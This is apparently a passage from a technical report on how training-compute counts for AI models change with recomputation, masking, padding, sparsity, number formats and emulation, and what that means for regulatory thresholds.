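In the cases so far, an engineer could calculate the number of operations before training starts. But in some attention programs, the amount of work also depends on the scores. Softmax subtracts the largest score in each row before taking exponentials, to keep the results within range. FlashAttention-4 reads the scores one block at a time, so a later block may contain a larger score than any before it. The program would then normally have to multiply its earlier results by a correction factor.

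Zadouri and colleagues skip this correction unless the largest score has risen enough to change the results by a factor of more than 256, and the division at the end of softmax cancels the effect of skipping it. The number of corrections therefore depends on the model's parameters and the text it is processing. Even if every block needed one, the corrections would take only about one multiplication per score, or 0.2% of the matrix operations.

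Stashuk and colleagues' program goes further when tokens attend only to earlier ones. For all but the shortest sequences, it takes the largest score from the first block and uses it for the whole row. It then checks whether the results are within a safe numerical range. If a group of 128 rows fails, the program recomputes a tile of 256 rows with the ordinary method, including both matrix products.

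In tests with a head size of 128, no group failed. With a head size of 64, one group out of 24,576 failed at a sequence length of 16,384, and five out of 49,152 failed at 32,768. Recomputing the affected tiles adds at most about 0.04% to the forward pass of attention, even if they are the last tiles in their sequences, which take almost twice as much work as the average tile. Repeated runs on the same data flagged the same groups, so the count is reproducible, but nobody can know it exactly before running the program on the data.

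The tests used only one set of normally distributed random numbers for each sequence length. Scores in a real model can be much less regular, so failures could be more common during training. If every tile failed, the program would do the forward pass of attention twice. This would not change the model FLOP, but for the reference run's sequences of 8,192 tokens it would add about 1.4% to the operations executed, several times as much as moving every exponential into software would add.

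## Repeated, skipped and zero-valued operations

Moving exponentials to another unit changes the reference run's operation count by well under 1%. A shortage of memory can change a count far more, because developers can repeat part of the model's arithmetic instead of storing the results. In the extreme case, the chips execute a third more operations to produce the same model.

### Full recomputation

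In the forward pass, each layer produces intermediate results called activations. The backward pass uses them again, because the chips calculate how to change a weight matrix by multiplying the error signal by that matrix's inputs. The backward pass starts at the last layer, so the chips have to keep the first layer's activations until the end of the training step.

Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, calculate how much memory this takes. In a standard transformer with 16-bit numbers, the activations of one layer for one sequence take

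s × h × (34 + 5as/h) bytes

where s is the sequence length, h the model's width and a the number of attention heads. OpenAI's GPT-3 has a width of 12,288 and 96 heads, so for 2,048 tokens the expression in brackets comes to 114. That makes 2.9 gigabytes per layer and 275 gigabytes for all 96 layers, while each A100 chip in the study's tests has 80 gigabytes. If the program stores only the input to each layer, the 114 falls to 2 and the total to 4.8 gigabytes.

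When the backward pass reaches a layer, the program recomputes the missing activations by running that layer forward again from its stored input. Full recomputation adds a second forward pass of about 2ND operations, which turns 6ND into 8ND. A run of 8 × 10^24 operations by the first count is 1.07 × 10^25 by the second, so it exceeds the European threshold only if recomputation is counted. The same is true of California's threshold for runs between 7.5 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations by the first count, and California's law doesn't mention recomputation.

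On the reference run, full recomputation would have raised the count from 3.8 × 10^25 to 5.1 × 10^25. The repeated operations alone would have exceeded the European threshold. Meta avoided full recomputation for the 8,192-token sequences, which made up most of the run. Fully recomputing every layer in the long-sequence stage would have raised the total by only about 3%.

Recomputation can increase time by a larger percentage than it increases operations. For one layer of a model with 22 billion parameters, Korthikanti and colleagues measured 19.6 milliseconds without recomputation and 27.2 with it, an increase of 39% instead of the expected 33%. Their program overlaps part of the backward pass with communication between chips, so the backward pass takes less than twice as long as the forward pass, and a second forward pass adds more than a third to the total time. An operation count based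 on peak rate and time would also rise by 39%.

### Partial recomputation

Most developers don't need to recompute every activation. In GPT-3, the tables of attention scores and weights take up 80 of the 114 units of activation memory but account for few of the operations. Korthikanti and colleagues therefore store the other activations and recompute only the two attention products and the softmax between them. This selective recomputation reduces activation memory by 70%.

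According to the study, selective recomputation adds 2.7% to GPT-3's operation count, which looks three times too high. By the study's own figures, the forward attention products take 4s²h operations per layer and a complete forward and backward pass takes 72sh² + 12s²h, so repeating the products once would add 0.9% for GPT-3. The printed formula adds 12s²h, as if the program repeated them three times. On the reference run's 8,192-token sequences, selective recomputation would add 1.4%, or 2.8% if the count includes masked attention scores.

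The amount of recomputation can also differ between chips in the same run. Large runs often divide the layers among groups of chips. The groups with later layers hold activations for a shorter time, and many of them need no recomputation. One version of the training program stores activations for as many batches as memory allows and recomputes only the rest, so a developer counting hardware FLOP would need a separate figure for each group.

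Some operations are repeated even when a developer has switched activation checkpointing off. The program in *FlashAttention-2* (2023), like the later FlashAttention-4, recomputes the table of scores, which adds a fifth matrix product to attention's backward pass. If Meta's attention program did the same, it executed about 0.7% more operations than the model required on the 8,192-token sequences. For the whole run, the excess is at most about 1.2%, assuming that all the long-context tokens came in full-length sequences.

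Researchers disagree about whether to count this fifth product. *Better Models, Faster Training* (2026), a paper on models for single-cell biology, includes it and sets the backward pass at 2.5 times the forward pass. *MassAlloc Attention* (2026) also includes it. *ForgeTrain* (2026), which counts the operations of each part of a model separately, sets the backward pass at twice the forward pass and so leaves it out.

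The Commission's exemption covers "recomputation of activations to save memory", which includes full and selective recomputation as well as the fifth product. Its wording doesn't cover work that chips repeat for other reasons. For example, the attention program by Stashuk and colleagues recomputes a tile when its numbers leave the safe range. A run that fails also has to repeat the steps since its last saved state. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of the reference run, or about one every three hours. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures at this rate reduced utilisation by about 1%, so the repeated steps were probably a small part of the total. A provider could leave the lost steps out of its count under the Commission's general rule, because they contribute nothing to the final model.

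### Scores that tokens may not use

In most language models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, a restriction called a causal mask. A sequence of 8,192 tokens has 67 million possible scores per attention head, and the mask removes almost half of them. A simple program computes all the scores and then replaces the masked ones so that softmax turns them into zeros.

*FlashAttention-2* describes a program that divides the table into blocks and skips any block that the mask covers completely. With blocks of 128 by 128, it computes 2,080 of the 4,096 blocks, slightly more than half, because the mask covers only part of each block on the diagonal. The program runs 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as without a mask.

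The papers that established the usual formulas differ on whether to count half the table or all of it. According to *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Kaplan and colleagues (2020) count only the scores that tokens may use, while Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) and Narayanan and colleagues (2021) count the full table.

*FlashAttention-2* uses both conventions. To measure the speed of attention alone, it halves the count for the mask but includes the fifth backward product, which gives 7s²h operations per layer and sequence. To measure the training speed of whole models, it leaves out the fifth product but counts the full table, to stay consistent with earlier papers, and this gives 12s²h. Both counts exceed the 6s²h that the model's mathematics requires.

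An operation count can describe a program that nobody has run. *Vision-LSTM* (2024), a paper on an image model with a similar mask, leaves the masked half of the model's table out of its count because an optimised program could skip it.

On the reference run's 8,192-token sequences, the attention products add 8% to 6ND if the full table is counted, and 4% otherwise. Over the whole run, with the long sequences included at full length, they add about 15% with the full table (4.4 × 10^25 operations in total) and about 7% without it (4.1 × 10^25).

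The difference matters more for a model trained only on long sequences. With 131,072 tokens and the reference model's dimensions, the full-table count is 40% higher than the count of usable scores, which exceeds the Commission's 30% margin. For such long sequences, Erben and colleagues recommend more detailed formulas from Narayanan and colleagues, who count the full table. A developer who used those formulas would report operations that an efficient program skips.

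Meta also used a mask that stops tokens from attending to other documents in the same sequence. If a sequence of 8,192 tokens contains four documents of equal length, each token attends to about 1,000 others on average instead of 4,000, and the attention products add 1% to 6ND instead of 4%. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts attention with this kind of mask at about 2% of model FLOP and omits it from the count.

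Meta mentions that the document mask made the work uneven. This suggests its program skipped at least some of the masked scores, because a program that computed them all would do the same work for every sequence. An exact count would therefore depend on the lengths of the documents in the training data.

A program can also skip work on scores that the mask allows. The one in *MassAlloc Attention* computes every allowed score but does most of the remaining work only for those it selects. If it selected 10% of them, its attention would take about 36% of the usual operations. The operations that compute the discarded scores still belong in a count of model FLOP, because the selection depends on those scores.

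### Padding and table lookups

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small network called a router sends each token to a few of the model's many sub-networks, called experts. The number of tokens per expert varies, but chips work most efficiently on batches of equal size. Some programs therefore give every expert the same number of token slots and fill the unused ones with zeros, which is called padding.

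Suppose 8,000 tokens go to eight experts with 1,250 places each. The chips process 10,000 places, 2,000 of them empty, so the expert layers take 25% more operations than the tokens require. If more than 1,250 tokens are assigned to the same expert, the program may skip the surplus tokens in that layer, and a 6ND estimate then includes operations that no chip performs. Other programs only pad each expert's tokens to a whole number of blocks. With blocks of 128, an expert with 1,000 tokens has 1,024 places, which is 2.4% more work.

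The reference model is dense, so it had no such padding. Its feed-forward layers hold 81% of its parameters. If they had been expert layers with 25% padding, the chips would have executed 20% more operations, for a total of 4.6 × 10^25. The 6ND estimate excludes the extra operations because it counts only real tokens. *Better Models, Faster Training* also excludes operations on the empty tokens that a program adds to fill up sequences.

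In the first step of a language model, a program can also either skip zeros or multiply by them. This step replaces each token with a list of numbers from a table. The program can fetch the token's row, which takes no multiplications, or multiply the whole table by a list of zeros with a single one. *ELECTRA* (2020), a paper on an early language model, notes that this dense multiplication is faster than a lookup on some chips.

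With the reference model's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the multiplication takes 4.2 billion operations per token, nearly all of them on zeros. This is less than 0.2% of 6N, and the backward pass could add the same amount. The 6ND estimate already includes more than both passes combined, because it counts six operations per token for each of the table's 2.1 billion parameters, but *Beam Model Technical Report* leaves the input table out of N.

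### Sparse parameters

NVIDIA's 2:4 sparsity pattern sets two of every four neighbouring parameters to zero. The matrix units skip the corresponding multiplications, which doubles their peak rate.

Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the operations on non-zero parameters and adjusting N to match. If Meta had trained the reference model with the 2:4 pattern throughout, N would have halved and the count would have been 1.9 × 10^25. The chips would have executed more operations than that, because the matrix units could have skipped operations only in products that contain the parameters. At each weight matrix, the forward product and the one that passes the error signal back contain them. The third product multiplies activations by the error signal, and neither has the 2:4 pattern.

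The count then falls from six operations per parameter and token to four, for a total of 2.5 × 10^25. This requires the zeros to follow the pattern along both the rows and the columns of the matrix, because the forward product runs along one and the backward product along the other. If the zeros follow it in only one direction, the count is five, for a total of 3.2 × 10^25.

Erben and colleagues advise developers who use the hardware method to substitute the corresponding peak rate. The H100's sparse peak is 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but half of these are multiplications that the chip skips. If a developer uses this peak and a utilisation that also includes the skipped operations, the count for a sparse product is twice the number the chip performs. The study's two methods would then disagree by a factor of two. The US export rule avoids this problem by using only dense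 rates.

### Matrix products with fewer multiplications

Strassen's method multiplies two matrices using seven block products instead of eight. If Meta had applied it once to every matrix product in the reference run, the chips would have executed about 3.3 × 10^25 operations instead of 3.8 × 10^25. Applying it again inside each block takes 49 products instead of 64, which would reduce the total to 2.9 × 10^25.

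In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and improve algorithms, had found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for Strassen's method. Mathematicians soon found a version for real numbers, which training uses. Applied to blocks, it would bring the reference run to 2.8 × 10^25 operations, only 2% below the count for two rounds of Strassen's method.

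No leading developer is known to have trained a frontier model with any of these methods, although most publish little about their programs. AlphaEvolve cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by about 1%, but it did so by finding a better way to divide a matrix product into blocks, which did not reduce the number of multiplications.

Memory traffic is one reason to avoid Strassen's method. At its peak rate, an H100 multiplies two 16-bit matrices with 16,384 rows and columns in 8.9 milliseconds, and doing an eighth fewer multiplications would save 1.1 milliseconds. But the method also needs 18 additions of blocks, which move about 7 gigabytes if the program reads and writes every block separately. That takes 2.2 milliseconds at the H100's memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second. A carefully written program can merge many of the additions with the products, but the method is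 also less accurate, a disadvantage with 16-bit numbers.

If developers overcome these problems, it will matter whether the count is defined as the operations executed or the number given by the ordinary formula. With one round of Strassen's method, a run of up to 1.14 × 10^25 operations by the ordinary formula would execute fewer than 10^25. With two rounds, the same would be true of a run of up to 1.3 × 10^25.

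### Whether to count everything the chips execute

The Frontier Model Forum excludes recomputation because it says this adds no capability. The European Commission lists recomputation among compute that "need not be included", which strictly speaking also allows a provider to include it.

The American technical note to entry 4E091 probably excluded it as well. In 2022, Korthikanti and colleagues defined model FLOP as the operations required "regardless of the implementations and hardware limitations". The 2025 note uses almost the same words, which is good evidence that the Bureau of Industry and Security meant model FLOP.

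In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Stephen Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue instead that developers should count all the compute they use on a model. (Stephen Casper is not the Jared Casper of the NVIDIA study.) They describe the Forum's exclusions, including recomputation, as loopholes. A developer with an incentive to report a low figure could move work into an exempt category. Casper and his colleagues would also count multiplications by zero, because the hardware carries them out and the techniques that produce them often improve the model. These multiplications arise from sparsity and from dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training.

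The table gives the reference run's count under both approaches, in units of 10^25 operations. The first column of figures uses 6ND.

| Hypothetical change to the run | Model FLOP | Operations executed |
|---|---|---|
| Full recomputation | 3.8 | 5.1 |
| 25% padding in the feed-forward layers | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| 2:4 sparsity in both directions | 1.9 (non-zero parameters) or 3.8 (all) | 2.5 |
| One round of Strassen's method | 3.8 | 3.3 |
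| Two rounds of Strassen's method | 3.8 | 2.9 |

The Forum's argument is convincing for recomputation, because the chips calculate the same numbers twice and the model is the same as if they had stored them. Counting the repeated operations would also give developers an incentive to switch from full to selective recomputation. That switch could cut the operations executed by about a quarter and bring a run from 1.07 × 10^25 down to about 8.1 × 10^24, below the European threshold, without changing the model.

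Dropout may improve a model, but multiplying by the zeros it creates does not add to that improvement. *Vision-LSTM* gives an example with a related technique that drops whole blocks of the model at random during training. A program can compute a dropped block and then mask the result, or it can skip the block. If training drops 10% of the blocks, a program that computes and masks them does 11% more work on the blocks than one that skips them, and both produce the same model.

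Counting everything can also be the more lenient rule. Strassen's method would lower a developer's count by an eighth or more under this rule, but it wouldn't change a count based on the ordinary formula. Casper and his co-authors presumably don't intend this, since they want to prevent gaming.

The concern about gaming is stronger when a developer counts from the hardware. Suppose monitoring tools show 1.1 × 10^25 executed operations, and the developer says a quarter of them were recomputation. The reported count falls to 8.3 × 10^24. A regulator who sees only the chips and the hours can't check this. Erben and colleagues advise against excluding specific techniques for a similar reason, since measurements of a chip's utilisation don't show which technique each operation belonged to. But a regulator who knows the number of parameters and tokens can use 6ND to calculate a figure without recomputation,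 and could easily detect a false claim.

Erben and colleagues write that sparsity reduces the computation a model needs while maintaining its capabilities. If that is right, a developer who counted only non-zero parameters could halve the count of an equally capable model. A regulator who excludes recomputation because it adds no capability would then have reason to include the multiplications that a sparse model skips. How much capability a model keeps when it trains with this sparsity pattern from the start has to be tested, and may differ between models.

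Casper and colleagues' argument is stronger when an exclusion covers a whole activity. They point out that the reported cost of DeepSeek-V3, under $6 million, left out the training of another model that it had learned from. Exempting such teacher models can leave an entire training run of any size uncounted. Full recomputation, by contrast, repeats each forward pass only once, so excluding it removes at most a quarter of the operations that the chips execute.

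## Shorter number formats and emulated arithmetic

Recomputation and padding change how many operations a chip executes, while the number format changes how much work each operation takes. Multiplying two 4-bit numbers needs much less circuitry than multiplying two 16-bit numbers, so a chip can do several 4-bit multiplications in the time one 16-bit multiplication takes. The European annex counts a multiplication in either format as one operation.

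A floating-point number has a sign bit, exponent bits that set its size, and fraction bits that hold its digits. Meta trained the reference run in BF16, a 16-bit format. A common 8-bit format has four exponent bits and three fraction bits. The 4-bit format has two exponent bits and one fraction bit, so it can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives.

### What each step does to speed

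The table gives peak rates for dense matrices in trillions of operations per second, from Ozaki, Uchino and Imamura's *Ozaki Scheme II* (2025).

| Format and unit | A100 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, general-purpose units | 19.5 | 67 | 80 |
| Shortened 32-bit (TF32), matrix units | 156 | 494 | 1,100 |
| 16-bit, matrix units | 312 | 989 | 2,250 |
| 8-bit, matrix units | 624 (integers only) | 1,979 | 4,500 |
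| 4-bit floating-point, matrix units | none | none | 9,000 |

Starting from 16 bits, each halving of the number of bits doubles the rate. Going from ordinary 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic increases the rate much more, by a factor of 28 on the B200, because the work also moves from the general-purpose units to the matrix units. On the B300, however, 4-bit arithmetic is three times as fast as 8-bit, according to NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025).

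At 40% utilisation, B200s would need about 11.7 million chip-hours for the reference run in 16-bit numbers. At the same utilisation, the chips would need 2.9 million if every operation used 4-bit numbers. The operation count would be 3.8 × 10^25 in both cases. Counting operations equally regardless of number format therefore weakens the link between the threshold and the cost of training, because switching from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers cuts the chip-hours needed to reach 10^25 operations from 3.1 million to under 0.8 million.

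Real gains are smaller, because the chip has to convert and rescale numbers and some layers stay in longer formats. If 16% of the operations remain in 16-bit numbers and the rest run four times as fast, the whole run is only 2.7 times as fast.

### An 8-bit run: DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, was the first large open model trained in 8-bit floating-point numbers, according to DeepSeek's review, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the company's engineers divided the arithmetic between two kinds of execution unit.

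For most weight matrices, the training run used 8-bit inputs in all three matrix products. Attention, normalisation, the input table and the output layer stayed in 16- or 32-bit numbers. The master copy of the parameters did too, because a small update would be lost to rounding when added to an 8-bit number.

Before each product, the program divides the numbers into groups and scales each group so that its largest value fits the format. A group contains 128 activations or a block of 128 × 128 parameters. Because the groups are small, an unusually large value reduces the accuracy of only the few other values in its group.

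Adding up the products caused a second problem. DeepSeek trained on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, whose matrix units keep only about 14 bits when they add 8-bit products. In a test with 4,096 products per sum, this caused errors of up to nearly 2%. The program therefore copies the partial sum to the general-purpose units after every 128 products. These units multiply it by the scaling factors and add it to a 32-bit running total while the matrix units work on another part of the matrix product.

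This adds about one multiply-accumulate on the general-purpose units for every 128 on the matrix units, or 0.8%. The same method would have added about 3 × 10^23 operations to the reference run. This increase is small, but far larger than the 0.01% from computing a quarter of FlashAttention-4's exponentials in software. At its 8-bit peak, each processor on an H100 does 4,096 multiply-accumulates per cycle, so handling the resulting 32 partial sums per cycle would occupy a quarter of its general-purpose units.

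DeepSeek asked chip makers to build this step into the matrix units, and NVIDIA's Blackwell chips now apply scaling factors in those units and add up the results in 32 bits. A developer who moved the same training program from an H800 to a B200 could drop the extra operations on the general-purpose units. Whether this lowers the executed count depends on whether the count includes the scaling inside the matrix units, which the peak rates appear to leave out.

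DeepSeek compared 8-bit and 16-bit training on two smaller models, with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, for about a trillion tokens. The loss differed by less than 0.25%, which the company considered within the normal randomness of training.

### Training in 4-bit numbers

4-bit training depends even more on scaling because so few values are available. In NVIDIA's NVFP4 format, each block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scaling factor, so each number takes 4.5 bits on average. The whole matrix also shares one 32-bit factor.

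In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, NVIDIA used a 4-bit format to train a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which is about 7 × 10^23 operations by the 6ND formula. The loss was less than 1% higher than in an 8-bit run of the same model for most of the training, and slightly more than 1.5% higher at the end. The 4-bit and 8-bit models scored almost the same on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning (62.58% and 62.62%), but the 4-bit model did worse on programming (56.7% and 59.5%).

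NVIDIA has since used the format to train a much larger model. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 55 billion active parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens. That makes 6.6 × 10^24 operations, two thirds of the European threshold. To estimate the effect on accuracy, NVIDIA took copies of the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and continued training each in 16-bit numbers for 74 billion tokens. On average, the 4-bit run's loss was less than 0.4% above theirs. This is a weaker test than a complete 16-bit run, because most of each copy's training had been in 4-bit arithmetic.

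In both models, NVIDIA kept about 15% of the network, mostly the last layers, in a format longer than 4 bits. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is necessary. When they used 4-bit numbers in every layer of a model with 8 billion parameters, training broke down after 300 billion tokens. With the last 15% in 16-bit numbers, training remained stable for a trillion tokens and ended with a loss less than 1.2% above that of a 16-bit run.

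The choice of method matters as much as the number of bits. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) compares ten ways of training the same 8-billion-parameter model with 4-bit numbers. After 160 billion tokens, the 4-bit runs' losses were 0.9% to 6.5% higher than the 16-bit run's. All of these runs have the same operation count under 6ND.

Some of these methods also add operations. Agrusa and colleagues multiply each group of 128 numbers by a matrix of +1s and −1s (a Hadamard transform) to spread an unusually large value over the whole group. Doing this as an ordinary matrix product takes 256 operations per number. For a layer with 16,384 inputs and outputs, transforming the inputs of both backward products adds about 0.8% to 6ND.

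The transform also has a well-known shortcut that needs only seven additions or subtractions per number and could run on the general-purpose units. This adds about 0.02% to the total operation count. Both methods give mathematically the same result, but this step's operation count differs by a factor of more than 30 depending on which unit an engineer uses.

### Whether every operation should count equally

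The European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both count every operation equally, whatever its precision. The evidence for this rule is thin. Erben and colleagues cite no experiment for their claim that 32-bit training is only marginally better than 16-bit training at the same count. They also don't compare 16-bit training with 8-bit or 4-bit training, where the question now matters. DeepSeek's tests support extending the rule to 8 bits, but the results for 4 bits are less clear.

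A 4-bit operation carries less information than a 16-bit one, which is an argument against counting them equally. Its inputs can take only 15 different values, compared with tens of thousands in a 16-bit format, so a model might need more 4-bit operations to learn the same thing. The US export measure, Total Processing Performance, weights each operation by its bit length.

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, use a similar weighting for the cost of training. Their formula is

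C = (6/16) × N × D × P

where P is the number of bits. For 16-bit training this equals 6ND, but an 8-bit operation counts half and a 4-bit operation a quarter. If Meta had done the reference run in 4-bit numbers, the weighted count would have been 9.5 × 10^24, just below the European threshold.

Which approach comes closer to measuring capability depends on how serious a loss gap of about 1% is. A rough conversion is possible with the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to language models in 2022:

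L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here L is the loss. The first term is the part that no amount of training can remove, and the other two shrink as the model and its data grow. For NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter run, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.15 + 0.09 = 1.94. The final gap of 1.5% is 0.029, more than a tenth of the part that further training can reduce. To close that gap, NVIDIA would have to increase both N and D by about half, which takes 2.2 times as many operations. By this measure, one of its 4-bit operations was worth about 45% of an 8-bit operation, close to the 50% that weighting by bits would give.

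Making up for a gap of 0.4%, as in *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, would take about 1.5 times as many operations on the reference run. A 4-bit operation would then be worth about two thirds of a 16-bit one, whereas it would count as only a quarter if operations were weighted by bits.

These figures are very approximate because, as Kumar and colleagues point out, the constants in such formulas vary a lot between studies. The difference is also smaller in benchmark scores than in losses. Still, counting all operations equally probably overstates a 4-bit run by up to a factor of about two, while weighting them by bits can understate one by more than that. Overstatement is the safer error for a threshold that only selects models for closer testing.

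### Scaling laws for precision

Researchers have tried to replace rough conversions like this one with a general law. Kumar and colleagues trained 465 small models in formats of 3 to 16 bits and found that shorter formats act like a reduction in the number of parameters:

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

N_eff is the effective number of parameters, and γ is a constant fitted to the results. The cube is there because the format affects the parameters, the activations and the attention computation separately. If compute is taken to be proportional to the number of bits, 7 to 8 bits minimises the loss at every compute budget. Below 4 bits, a model would need more than four times as many parameters to reach the same loss.

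Later studies found different optimal precisions. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) puts the best trade-off between compute and performance at 4 to 8 bits. With the improved training method in *QuEST* (2025), the optimum is around 4 bits, and training remains stable even at one bit.

The most recent law predicts that the best precision rises with the budget. Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, argue that rounding causes some error that further training can't remove. In their example, a single parameter has an ideal value of ¼, but the format holds only whole numbers. The best available value is 0, but their training procedure cycles through 1, 0, 0, 0 forever because the rounded value overshoots each time the stored value crosses ½. The average loss therefore stays above the lowest achievable loss, however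 long training lasts.

As a larger compute budget reduces the other errors, this persistent error makes up more of the total, and a longer format becomes worth the extra computing time. If 4-bit arithmetic is three times as fast as 16-bit, the law predicts that 8-bit numbers are the better choice in the forward pass above about 10^20 operations, and in both passes above about 5 × 10^22 (both figures in 16-bit equivalents). By this reasoning, a developer near the European threshold should not train mainly in 4-bit numbers.

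That is a long extrapolation, because the largest run in the study used about 2 × 10^20 operations, and NVIDIA had already trained *Nemotron 3 Ultra* with more than 30,000 times as many, mostly in 4-bit numbers. NVIDIA also found a smaller loss gap on that model than on its smaller ones, which is some evidence against a fixed error, though it measured the gap differently. A theoretical study, *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026), concludes that low precision need not limit accuracy if the model and the length of training both grow. It also finds that the stage at which a program rounds its numbers affects how quickly more compute reduces the error.

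Kim and colleagues' experiments also undermine the idea of a fixed weight for each number of bits. In a model with 430 million parameters, using 4-bit numbers only in the forward pass raised the loss by 0.9 to 1.2%. Using them only in the backward pass raised it by 0.3 to 0.7%, although the backward pass has twice as many operations. Unlike equal counting, weighting operations by their effect on capability would require a regulator to set separate weights for the two passes and revise them whenever training methods improved.

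A developer who copies researchers' compute figures into a notification could also report the wrong operation count. Kim and colleagues measure training compute in "BF16-equivalent FLOPs". They divide the number of operations by the speed-up from the shorter format, and assume that 8-bit training is 1.8 times as fast as 16-bit. An 8-bit run of 1.5 × 10^25 operations would come to 8.3 × 10^24 in this unit, but its count under the European rule is still 1.5 × 10^25.

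### BitNet and the 0.16ND formula

A number format can be so short that it removes the need for multiplication. In *BitNet* (2023), Wang, Ma and colleagues trained transformers with one-bit parameters. A later version, described in *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024), allows the values −1, 0 and 1. If four inputs are 3, 5, 2 and 7, and their parameters are 1, −1, 0 and 1, the result is 3 − 5 + 7 = 5. By the usual convention, this counts as four multiplications and four additions, but a circuit built for the purpose only needs to add, subtract or skip each input.

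For such models, Erben and colleagues recommend "calculating actual operations performed rather than theoretical full-precision equivalents". But their suggestion that the usual formula could fall from 6ND to 0.16ND is based on energy use. By their reading of the BitNet paper, the arithmetic of an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model uses 7.66 units of energy (5.21 for multiplications and 2.45 for additions), while BitNet's uses 0.20 (0.06 and 0.14). The first total is 38.3 times the second, and 6 divided by 38.3 is 0.16.

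This ratio compares energy use, not operation counts. BitNet does roughly as many additions as an ordinary model, but the energy for them falls by a factor of 17.5 because the numbers are shorter. The study's footnote also describes 0.16ND as a formula for inference (running a finished model), although the coefficient of 6 comes from training. The usual coefficient for inference is 2.

Counting the operations performed gives a very different answer, because replacing multiplications with additions can at most halve the operations in a product if the circuit still processes the zeros. In training, the saving would apply only to the two products that contain the parameters, as with sparse parameters, so the total would be 1 + 1 + 2 operations per parameter and token, or 4ND.

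Current chips wouldn't achieve even that saving. Kumar and colleagues explain that shortening only a model's parameters doesn't reduce the compute needed for training, because the chip still carries out the matrix products in high precision. The *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (2025) presents a model of this kind, which its developers published as a 16-bit master copy of the parameters for training and a compressed copy for inference only. The actual operation count for training such a model on today's matrix units is therefore about 6ND.

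The table applies each method to the reference run, as if Meta had trained a BitNet of the same size on the same data.

| Method | Formula | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Operations performed on current chips | 6ND | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Operations performed on a chip with addition-only units | 4ND | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Energy, smallest saving that Erben and colleagues quote (8.8 times) | 0.68ND | 4.3 × 10^24 |
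| Energy, Erben and colleagues' own calculation (38.3 times) | 0.16ND | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| Energy, saving in *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (71.4 times) | 0.08ND | 5.3 × 10^23 |

Both operation counts are above the European threshold, and all three energy figures are below it. The energy figures differ from each other by a factor of eight because the saving depends on model size, comparison format and chip generation.

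Energy use is also a poor guide to capability. The BitNet developers report that their model, with 2 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens, performs about as well as full-precision models of similar size. If so, it should have a similar operation count, about 4.8 × 10^22, but the 0.16ND formula gives 1.3 × 10^21. The formula also conflicts with the rule of equal counting, which Erben and colleagues otherwise support. An 8-bit multiplication uses less energy than a 16-bit one, yet the rule counts them the same. Erben and colleagues are right to tell developers to count the operations performed, and a developer who does so should ignore the 0.16.

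### Building long numbers from short ones

Emulation instead raises the operation count, because a chip replaces one long operation with many short ones. Chip makers have given most of the space on recent chips to short formats and cut back 64-bit arithmetic. The B300's 64-bit units are more than 90% slower than the previous generation's, as Hayashi, Hoshino and colleagues (2026) note in *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores*. Scientists who need 64-bit accuracy can now often get it faster by emulating it on the matrix units for short numbers.

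The method they use is the Ozaki scheme. It works like long multiplication. Suppose a machine can multiply only two-digit numbers and has to compute 1,234 × 5,678. It splits the numbers into 12 and 34, and 56 and 78, and then multiplies every pair:

- 12 × 56 = 672
- 12 × 78 = 936
- 34 × 56 = 1,904
- 34 × 78 = 2,652

It shifts each result to the correct place and adds them, which gives 6,720,000 + 93,600 + 190,400 + 2,652 = 7,006,652. The answer is exact but takes four multiplications instead of one.

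The Ozaki scheme does this with whole matrices. A program splits each 64-bit matrix into several matrices of short numbers, called slices, and multiplies the slices on the matrix units. The numbers in each slice are short enough that the matrix units can add up thousands of products without rounding. General-purpose units then combine the results into 64-bit numbers.

A 64-bit number has 53 significant bits, so it needs many slices, and the number of products grows with the square of the number of slices. *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (Mukunoki, 2025) used 8-bit floating-point numbers and needed 11 slices for each matrix, or 121 products.

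A newer version of the scheme uses remainders. To compute 17 × 23, a program can divide both numbers by 7, 11 and 13 and keep only the remainders. For 7 these are 3 and 2, whose product is 6. For 11 they are 6 and 1, whose product is also 6. For 13 they are 4 and 10, whose product, 40, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 13. The only whole number below 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001 that leaves the remainders 6, 6 and 1 is 391, which is the correct product.

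With remainders, the number of products grows only in proportion to the number of divisors. *Ozaki 2.5* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes a version that uses 12 divisors and 8-bit floating-point numbers. It needs three products per divisor plus one extra, so the chip computes 37 matrix products in 8-bit format to obtain one 64-bit product.

### How far emulation moves the count

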